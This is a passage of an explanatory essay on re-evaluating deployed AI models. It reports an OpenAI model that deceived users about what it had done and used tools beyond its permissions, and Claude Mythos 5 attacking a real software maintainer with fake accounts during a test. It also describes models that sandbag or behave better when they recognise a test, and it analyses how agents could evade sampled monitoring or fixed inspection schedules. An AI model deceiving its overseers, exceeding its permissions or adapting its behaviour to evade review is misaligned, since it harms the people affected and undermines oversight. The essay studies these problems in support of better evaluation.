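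The companies' early policies used more numerical thresholds. They called for new tests whenever "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for better methods, had doubled at OpenAI, quadrupled at Anthropic or grown sixfold at Google DeepMind. Such a rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it would have missed most of the changes described above, because adding a line to a system prompt or keeping a store of old refunds doesn't increase training compute. The newer wording can cover these cases, but only if someone decides that the change is significant.

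The EU code gives developers the most help in deciding when to update an assessment. Its examples of reasons to do so include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. If the developer itself plans the change, it has to finish updating the assessment before releasing the changed model.

Under the AI Act, a modification to a high-risk system is substantial if the provider's original assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance with the Act, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. The provider of a system that keeps learning can avoid this by describing the expected changes in advance. Such a description resembles the list of permitted changes in Zhang and Zhang's model for deciding whether a grant remains valid.

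A company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model can also become responsible for it as a provider. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most businesses that adapt a model use far less, and the software company with the coding agent almost certainly would too. An agent that writes code isn't normally a high-risk system, so neither rule would require the company to repeat its spring trial.

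These rules mainly address severe harms, so they shouldn't be expected to catch a 3% drop in coding quality. But serious changes can look just as minor in advance. OpenAI expected its GPT-4o update to be subtle, and Anthropic's engineers thought they were saving users some money. With SE-Agent's notes, nobody made a decision that could have triggered a review. Reviews at fixed intervals have an advantage because they don't depend on anyone noticing a change.

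### How much capability grows in six months

Whether six months is too long depends partly on how fast models improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

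If this trend continues, the horizon grows over $t$ months by a factor of

$$G(t) = 2^{t/3.6}$$

| Months since the evaluation | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times |
| 7 | 3.8 times |
| 12 | 10.1 times |

The evidence in Anthropic's current risk report can get to be about seven months old at most. At the current rate, the best public models could by then handle tasks nearly four times as long as the best models could when the company gathered its evidence.

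The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. That would put six-month growth between about 2.9 and 3.6 times. The horizon of any single model is less certain, since a systematic error in the human task times could change it by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

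Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity is mainly between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters less for today's models, but it is a reason not to treat the time horizon as a direct measure of ability.

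The trend is even less a measure of risk, partly because it compares the best models available at different dates. A company that keeps its agent on one model doesn't get a threefold increase after six months, but it may get one overnight if the vendor replaces the model.

Most of the tasks also have answers that a computer can check, and models do worse where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations they produced useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some dangerous projects probably depend on this kind of judgment, while others, such as breaking into computers, are much more like the tasks that models do well.

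Risk can also rise suddenly when a model gains a harmful capability that earlier models lacked. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. With suitable tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A growth factor of 1.8 or 3.2 could not have predicted when this would happen, and it doesn't account for the stronger safeguards that OpenAI then required for release.

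The horizon also does not measure what a model is inclined to do with its abilities. A model that can work for 27 hours may be either more honest or less honest than its predecessor.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short on safety.

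Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also worse at staying within its permissions, as it pushed ahead with tasks without asking and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

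The more capable version was less trustworthy, though it came only weeks after a model that OpenAI had been willing to release. Its behaviour had changed more than one might expect from the small step in version number. The check worked because OpenAI tested the new model and compared the results with the old one's.

In April 2025, OpenAI released the update because its scores were good, despite a few testers' unease. This time, the tests measured the problem. Zeff describes the decision as a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. This case can't show how many other models had similar faults that their developers' tests didn't measure.

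### Models in use before release

A check before public release can come too late to protect the developer's own staff and systems. Companies test new models in connected environments and may use them internally for weeks or months before release. The model may still be in training during that time, so each version differs from the last one anyone evaluated.

The rules cover this period unevenly. OpenAI's framework covers important agents used only inside the company if they are much more capable than earlier ones. In 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The EU code asks developers to run lighter evaluations at points in development that they set in advance, such as a certain amount of training compute or a new group of users. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a company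 puts a model on the market. The Act's explanatory introduction leaves out models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights aren't affected.

OpenAI has recently given the period more attention. Its August statement on the pace of development cited a security incident that occurred during a model evaluation and involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different precautions for three stages. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse when it releases them.

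On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also proposed an earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This would tie the check to the training that changes the model instead of to its release date. The guidelines are an early version, and OpenAI was still developing a framework to make them fixed practice.

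## Systems that behave differently when they are being tested

Some systems pass every check and then fail in use without having changed, because their behavior depends partly on whether they are being tested. Testing more often helps against drift and version changes, but it does not help with this problem.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The best-documented case involves cars. Regulators measure a car's emissions in a laboratory, where its wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed this test for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

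In a notice of violation dated 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained how Volkswagen and Audi diesel cars had passed emissions tests. Software in the engine's controller used readings such as speed and steering position to detect whether the car was undergoing the official test. During the test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road, the software weakened them, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the type of driving. The EPA put the number of cars at about 482,000.

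The car was the same on the test rollers and on the road, and an inspector who ran the official test every morning would have passed it each time.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was hard to blame the results on road conditions alone. Volkswagen first offered technical explanations and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted what the software did only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models.

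In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges, so its motive is not in doubt. Motive is much harder to establish with an AI model, because training could accidentally produce a switch that changes the model's behaviour, and then there would be no engineer to question. In 2024, researchers deliberately trained language models to change their behaviour according to the date stated in the prompt. This showed that a model could contain such a switch, but not that one had ever arisen by accident.

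### Why more tests of the same kind do not help

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is probably being tested. A simple calculation shows when it makes test results misleading. Suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of its tests and mistakes a share $d$ of its real tasks for tests. It does something harmful at a rate $r_T$ when it takes the task for a test and $r_U$ when it doesn't. Then

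$$\text{rate in real use} - \text{rate in tests} = (q - d)(r_U - r_T)$$

If the model recognises 90% of tests, never mistakes real work for a test, and does harm in 5% of the tasks it classifies as real but in none of the others, the measured rate of harm will be 0.5%, while the rate in real use is 5%. Running ten thousand tests instead of a hundred only makes the estimate of 0.5% more precise, so the people relying on it become more confident in the wrong figure.

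The gap disappears if the model can't tell tests from real work ($q = d$), or if it behaves the same way in both, however well it recognises tests. Counting how often a model mentions being tested therefore gives some information about the first bracket but none about the second.

A model might also act more recklessly in a test than in deployment because it infers that nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. This became a practical question in the summer of 2026.

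### A replay of the July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what new models can do, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations.

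In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for its approval. AISI found no resulting harm. Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI still didn't know how far the agent had believed this.

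UK AISI returned to the question in October with a post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the record of the worst run up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They condensed it into a summary, as agent software routinely does in long tasks, and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, some to make explicit that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and others to remove details that the model had misread as signs of a simulation.

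The researchers let the model continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator produced the results of the model's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions. After about four of them, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack (which includes preparing a further step) in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. The samples are small, so the true rate with the added section could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the drop from 25 to three is far too large to be chance.

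Five of the six other models in this comparison, all except Claude Opus 5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between answer and action.

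From these observations, Järviniemi and colleagues infer that Mythos 5 used a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human developers keep such a file. It made these mistakes more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also called the maintainer simulated increasingly often as the attack went on, but another model, asked to judge what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime, found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs and evidence for a link in one.

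A simpler explanation draws on *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong that distinguishes between knowing what an action would cause and giving that knowledge any weight when choosing what to do. After a long effort to get past an obstacle, a model might still be able to describe the harm if asked but not consider it while working. That fits another AISI result. Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the runs that continued the attack contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

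On either account, the model's statement that its target was simulated doesn't seem to have caused the attack. If it had, strong evidence that the target was real should have made attacks rarer. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says nothing around it is real.

### What the newer models said

AISI also built a broader test with 100 invented cybersecurity exercises. Each gave the model a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether the model attacked anyone outside the exercise. They ran each model between 200 and 500 times.

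| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
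| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might well attack if it expected less difficulty. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, since it ran out of room for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

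The zero for Opus 5.5 is hard to interpret for a different reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. The more recent Claude models raised it much more often, and they also attacked least. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Suspicion of being tested and better training could both have played a part, and these results don't show how much of the improvement each explains.

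Even the 2% figure depends on the method. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Being asked could prompt the model to consider that possibility, so 45% likely overstates how often it had the idea while working. The 2% could be an underestimate, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choices.

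GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may have behaved worse because it recognized the test. It correctly concluded that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have known that the outsiders it attacked didn't exist. However, in nearly all the runs in which it attacked, it also reasoned about undesirable consequences in the real world, and the attacks broke the rules of its task whether or not anybody could get hurt.

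The test's result also depended heavily on the scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 invented exercises, yet both frequently continued the attack in AISI's replay. In September, Anthropic had tested the same two models in a simulated version of a different Mythos 5 incident and found that they took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates". A company that had seen only the results of the invented exercises would have formed a much more favourable view of the same models.

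### Strategy or a correct guess

A model that recognises a test and behaves well may be acting strategically, to pass the test and stay free to do something else later. It may also be behaving as it would have if it had not recognised the test.

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (2025) reported that GPT-5 would sometimes deliberately underperform in an evaluation to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found that goals written into the system prompt strongly affected how deceptive the model was. The result therefore shows what a model may do when it has a goal to protect, but it is weaker evidence that the model has such goals when nobody supplies them.

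There is also support for the innocent reading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, the company's researchers eventually concluded that this wasn't malicious, since people also behave better when they think somebody cares. That is reassuring about motive, but if a model is more careful when it thinks somebody is watching, $r_U$ is still higher than $r_T$, whether the reason is cunning or something like ordinary weakness of will. The motive doesn't matter for judging whether last month's evaluation is a good guide to this month's work, but it matters more for predicting how the model would behave with greater abilities or a better opportunity.

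A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that it will be rewarded for following them, so its awareness of the test lowers its score. In some scenarios, late in a round of capabilities training, OpenAI found a model's reasoning about such matters so elaborate that it was hard to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

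### Reasoning about the effects of training

Reinforcement learning changes the model it tests, because it strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If the model takes this into account when choosing how to act, its behavior in training may not predict its behavior elsewhere, and its choices also affect what later versions will be like.

Apollo Research reported a case of such reasoning in October 2026, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on tasks in a large and varied set of simulated workspaces, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Apollo observed that the model occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions during training would shape future models. From what the model wrote, Apollo inferred that it was trying to protect goals it believed its developers wanted.

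If that inference is right, the motive was cooperative. Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning equally well to preserve them through the training meant to correct them. The report shows that this reasoning occurs only occasionally, and it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has succeeded in keeping any goal, good or bad.

### Evidence that could tell the readings apart

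The most direct approach is to make the test harder to distinguish from real work and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If the model is just as careful when it has no reason to suspect a test, it is much less likely that it was careful only because it was being tested.

UK AISI has been trying to make its alignment tests realistic since at least 2025. Its *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that realism matters more in these tests than in tests of ability, because they have to establish what a model will do, while tests of ability measure only what it can do. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated workplace for coding agents whose records the tested models couldn't reliably tell from those of real deployment. The scenarios played out in the workplace have to be convincing too. In its later tests of Claude Mythos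 Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, UK AISI found no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research, but all the models it tested could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to. The absence of sabotage is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish what the models would do in a case they took to be real.

Records of real use avoid the problem of making tests realistic, but they contain few chances for a model to do something seriously wrong. The July incident was an accidental test under real conditions. The people Mythos 5 targeted were real, and its behavior in nine of the 43 runs rules out the theory that it misbehaves only in simulations. There is no comparable evidence for the newer models, and nobody should try to get it the same way.

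Models also make the opposite mistake, taking real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI has reported a model voicing the idea that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. In the formula above, that makes $d$ small but not zero. A model that is careless whenever it thinks it is in a simulation will therefore occasionally be careless with someone's real files.

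Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the company's tests of the model, includes an estimate of how often the model recognised a test without mentioning it. Failure First, a site that analysed the card, gives the figure as about 29%. If that is roughly right, researchers who count only what models write would miss a good deal of evaluation awareness.

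Such a measurement covers only whether the model recognises the test. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the recognition and measure how behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Bad behaviour became more common in some cases, so part of the model's good conduct depended on recognising the test. Even then, it behaved about as well as the company's other recent models, or better. This suggests that there is a real gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in use, but that its good conduct was not all pretence. However, suppressing internal activity can have side effects, and the altered model isn't quite the one that people use.

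## The arithmetic of periodic and random checks

If a model can recognise a test, repeating the test won't make the result more trustworthy. But even a check the model can't recognise covers only one moment, or one part of an agent's work. The chance that it misses something depends on its timing and how much it examines, and can be calculated using standard results from statistics and security research.

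### Fixed and random timing

Suppose somebody at the software company switches off the coding agent's sandbox, the barrier that keeps its commands away from other systems, and switches it back on two days later. A colleague inspects the settings every seven days. If the two days are equally likely to fall anywhere in her weekly cycle, she has two chances in seven of inspecting while the sandbox is off. In general, if checks come every $T$ days and a condition lasts $d$ days, with $d$ less than $T$, the chance that a check finds it is

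$$P_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{d}{T}$$

She could instead inspect at random times, at an average rate of $\lambda$ checks a day. The chance that at least one check falls within the $d$ days is then

$$P_{\text{random}} = 1 - e^{-\lambda d}$$

Both results come from the standard timing models that *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) used to study contests between attackers and defenders. The table compares a check every seven days with random checks that average one a week ($\lambda = 1/7$).

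| How long the condition lasts | Fixed checks | Random checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 day | 14% | 13% |
| 2 days | 29% | 25% |
| 7 days | 100% | 63% |
| 14 days | 100% | 86% |

Random checks do worse than fixed checks because they sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps elsewhere. About one gap in seven lasts more than two weeks. Random checks also take seven days on average to find a fault that persists, compared with three and a half for fixed checks.

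The figures for fixed checks assume that the timing of the fault is independent of the schedule. Someone who knows that the inspection takes place every Monday morning can keep the sandbox off from Monday afternoon to Wednesday, which reduces the chance of discovery from 29% to zero. The same can happen by accident if an automated job switches the sandbox off every Saturday and on again every Sunday, because the Monday inspection will never find it off.

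With random checks, the chance stays at 25% even for someone who knows the average rate and the date of every past check, because neither helps predict the next one. This protection works only if nobody can tell when a check is about to start. Random delays failed in the file races because attackers could tell when each call had begun.

Engineers face the same choice when they check small connected devices, such as sensors, for malicious software. In remote attestation, a trusted computer requests a cryptographic summary of a distant device's memory and compares it with the expected value. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, pointed out that malware can avoid detection by leaving the device before each check. They proposed having the device measure itself at irregular intervals calculated from a secret key. The device must also hide the timer from every program running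 on it, because malware that could read the timer could leave before the next measurement.

In their example, each interval between checks has a minimum and a maximum length. The maximum prevents very long gaps, but the minimum leaves a short period after each check when no other check can happen. If the company's inspector always waited at least three days, a two-day fault that began just after an inspection would always go undetected. Only fully random checks leave no such period, but they have no maximum gap.

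Checking more often helps, but it has a cost. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) explains that repeated measurements always leave gaps, so they can catch all short-lived malware only if they come faster than any malware can enter and leave. The share of processing time left for the device's real work is

$$U = \frac{C_{\text{app}}}{C_{\text{app}} + C_{\text{RA}}}$$

where $C_{\text{app}}$ is the processing time between measurements and $C_{\text{RA}}$ is the time that each measurement takes. Carpent and colleagues reported that one simple device needed seven seconds to measure ten kilobytes of memory. If it also ran its ordinary program for seven seconds between measurements, it would spend half its time checking itself, and malware that needed only five seconds could still escape.

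A check can also miss a fault that is present. *Breast cancer screening with mammography in women aged 40–49 years* models this by giving each screening a fixed chance of finding a detectable tumour. If the company's inspector notices a disabled sandbox 80% of the time, her chance of catching the two-day fault falls from 29% to 23%. For a lasting fault, the chance of discovery rises to 96% by the second inspection and 99% by the third, provided that the inspections are independent. They are not independent if she doesn't know which setting to look at, because she will then miss the fault every week.

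Carpent and colleagues also distinguished how often a device records its state from how often anyone reads the records. Frequent recording makes a short-lived fault less likely to be missed in the records, while frequent reading shortens the detection delay. An AI agent's software can usually record every tool call, so a fault that lasts an hour can still be visible in the log a month later, but a person or program has to read the log to find it.

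### Sampling an agent's sessions

Suppose the company's agent works in sessions, each running from a request to a finished result, and reviewers read a random sample. The coverage $q$ is the share of sessions they read, and the sensitivity $s$ is the probability that they recognise a harmful session when they read it. Each harmful session then has a probability $qs$ of being caught. If there are $n$ harmful sessions and each is an independent chance, the probability of catching at least one is

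$$P(\text{at least one detection}) = 1 - (1 - qs)^n$$

Veterinary researchers use the same calculation to decide whether a herd is infected. *Prevalence of Mycobacterium avium in Slaughter Pigs Based on Serological Monitoring Results* multiplies the share of infected pigs by the sensitivity of the blood test, then calculates the chance that 36 samples include at least one positive result.

The next table assumes that reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful sessions they read.

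| Harmful sessions | 5% coverage | 20% coverage | Full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 34% | 83% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At 5% coverage, reviewers will almost certainly catch an agent that does the same harmful thing a hundred times, but on average they will first catch it on the 25th occasion. If the agent inserts a small security flaw in each session, engineers can go back through the log and repair the earlier 24. If it deletes the only copy of a customer's records, there may be no second occasion, and reviewers have a 96% chance of missing the first.

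Full coverage would raise the chance of detecting that single deletion to 80%, but the records would still be gone. Reviewing actions afterward can prevent repeats and sometimes limit the damage. To prevent an irreversible action, the company needs to check it before it happens.

Only the product of coverage and sensitivity matters in this formula. Careful readers who read 5% of sessions and recognise 80% of the harmful ones they read catch as many as a crude automatic filter that examines every session and recognises 4% of the harmful ones. A filter that recognised 30% would catch more than seven times as many. It might also raise many false alarms, which somebody would have to investigate and which the formula ignores.

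Drug testing in sport shows how unlikely a single check can be to catch a violation. According to the broadcaster RNZ, Hermann and Henneberg (2014) calculated in *Anti-doping systems in sports are doomed to fail* that one random test would catch a doping athlete less than 3% of the time, and twelve tests a year would do so 33% of the time. To catch every cheat, authorities would have to test each athlete up to 50 times a year, at a cost of at least $30,000 per athlete.

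Twelve independent tests, each with a 3% chance of detection, would give a combined chance of about 31%, close to the reported figure. Fifty such tests would reach only 78%, and independent random tests can never reach 100%. To be certain of detecting a drug, the gap between tests must be no longer than the time the drug stays detectable, as with checks at fixed intervals.

### What a clean sample rules out

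Now suppose the reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions and find nothing wrong. The true rate of harmful sessions might be zero, but it might also be low enough for a sample of this size to miss. Statisticians set an upper limit by asking which rate $p$ would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 1,000 clean sessions the limit is about 0.3%. If the agent runs 100,000 sessions a month, 300 of them would be harmful at a rate of 0.3%.

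The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, at least 95% of such samples would contain one or more harmful sessions. A company that wants more confidence has to accept a higher limit, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends a formula that allows other levels. At 99% confidence, the limit for 1,000 clean sessions is about 0.46%.

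Reviewers can also use the calculation to plan how many sessions to read. By the rule of three, they have to read about 3,000 to detect a rate of one harmful session in 1,000, and about three million to detect a rate of one in a million. *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, a report on a disease of deer, similarly calculates the lowest infection rate that the number of animals tested would probably have revealed.

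These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful session they read. With sensitivity $s$, the limit becomes roughly

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

For 1,000 clean sessions, a sensitivity of 80% raises the limit from 0.3% to about 0.38%, and a sensitivity of 10% raises it to 3%. *Classical Scrapie Did Not Re-occur in Goats After Cleaning and Disinfection* describes a similar correction for a brain disease of sheep and goats. A rapid test had found the disease in 0.5% of a herd, but in another study it had detected only 61 of 117 infected goats, so the researchers doubled the expected rate to 1% when deciding how many animals to test.

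The goat researchers could estimate sensitivity because a more thorough examination had found 114 of the 117 cases. Reviewers of an AI agent rarely have a more thorough examination to compare with their own. They can plant harmful sessions in the sample and count how many they recognise, but these include only the kinds of harm that somebody thought of. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a medical trial found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

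The limit also applies only to the agent that produced the sessions. If the vendor replaced the model after the first 600, only the other 400 come from the current version, and the limit for that version is 0.75%. Reviewers who keep one running total across updates will be too confident in the current version.

### When failures come in groups

The detection formula and the rule of three both assume that sessions fail independently, but software failures are often correlated because many sessions share the same model, instructions and tools.

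Suppose the 1,000 sessions come from 50 projects, 20 from each, and a fault affects either every session in a project or none. Reviewers then learn no more about this fault from reading 20 sessions in a project than from reading one. They have in effect examined 50 cases, so even if they find no faults, the fault could still be present in about 6% of projects. To learn more, they would have to sample more projects. Failures from Anthropic's 2025 routing error were similarly grouped by server.

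The reviewers' own mistakes can also be related. In the detection formula, a sensitivity of 80% means that each harmful session they read gives them a fresh 80% chance. Suppose instead that they always recognise 80% of the kinds of harm and never recognise the other 20%. If an agent repeats one kind of harm a hundred times and they read 5% of its sessions, the chance of discovery is

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.95^{100}) \approx 80\%$$

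With independent chances it was 98%. Both calculations give 4% for a single harmful session, so the error from assuming independence grows as the behaviour is repeated, and repeated behaviour is what sampling is supposed to catch. Reading more sessions doesn't help with the last 20%. A different reviewer might, unless it overlooks the same things as the first, as two monitors built on the same model may well do.

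Sampling is least effective when the harm depends on which sessions are sampled. If an agent can tell which sessions reviewers will read and behaves badly only in the others, 5% coverage gives no chance of detection. The statistics above assume that the agent does not adapt its behavior to the reviews, an assumption that game theory drops.

### Inspection games

Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, studied an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events that might be secret nuclear tests. He noted that the inspected country may tamper with the pool the inspector samples from to make detection less likely. Work on such problems grew into the theory of inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the theory's later uses in accounting, insurance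 and environmental monitoring.

In Dresher's game, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods to inspect. The other player, the inspectee, can break the rules in at most one period and can count the visits so far. The inspectee can safely cheat after the last visit if the inspector uses it early, or at the start if the inspector always saves it for the end. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) explains that both players therefore choose at random in each period while the inspector has some visits left but too few to cover every remaining period.

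Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works through a simpler case, ticket checks on public transport. Let $f$ be the fare, $b$ the fine and $e$ the cost of checking one passenger. At equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the inspector checks each passenger with probability

$$p^* = \frac{f}{b}$$

and a share $e/b$ of passengers travel without a ticket. With a fare of 3 euros, a fine of 60 and a cost of 1.50 per check, the inspector checks 5% of passengers and 2.5% don't pay. A passenger who never buys a ticket then pays 3 euros a trip in fines on average, the same as the fare. If inspectors checked less often, everybody who cared only about money would stop paying.

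In this model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspection. In Munich in 1997, the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost, although the fare, the fine and the frequency of checks roughly matched the formula. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not truly random, since regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work. He also blames inspectors for paying too little attention to differences in when and how far people travelled.

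Avenhaus then turns to treaties, where the aim is to prevent violations altogether. If an inspected state gains $d$ from an undetected violation and loses $b$ from a detected one, it will comply only if

$$\text{probability of detection} > \frac{d}{b + d}$$

If the gain and the penalty are equal, the inspector has to detect more than half of all violations to deter them. The 4% chance of detection from the sampling example would deter a single violation only if the penalty were more than 24 times the gain.

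False alarms complicate this result. If the state always complied, every alarm would be false, and the inspector would be better off not inspecting. The state could then profit by cheating. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this cycle by committing to an inspection policy and announcing it credibly. In a talk on a version of Dresher's game in which somebody steals nuclear material in stages, von Stengel likewise describes how an inspector can bring about legal behaviour by committing to a random strategy, as long as some inspections remain.

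After six months without finding a problem, the company's reviewers may similarly feel that reading 5% of the agent's sessions is a waste of time and be tempted to read fewer. Fixing the rate in advance guards against this. The company can announce the rate without weakening the check, as long as it keeps secret which sessions it picks.

### FlipIt and opponents who learn the schedule

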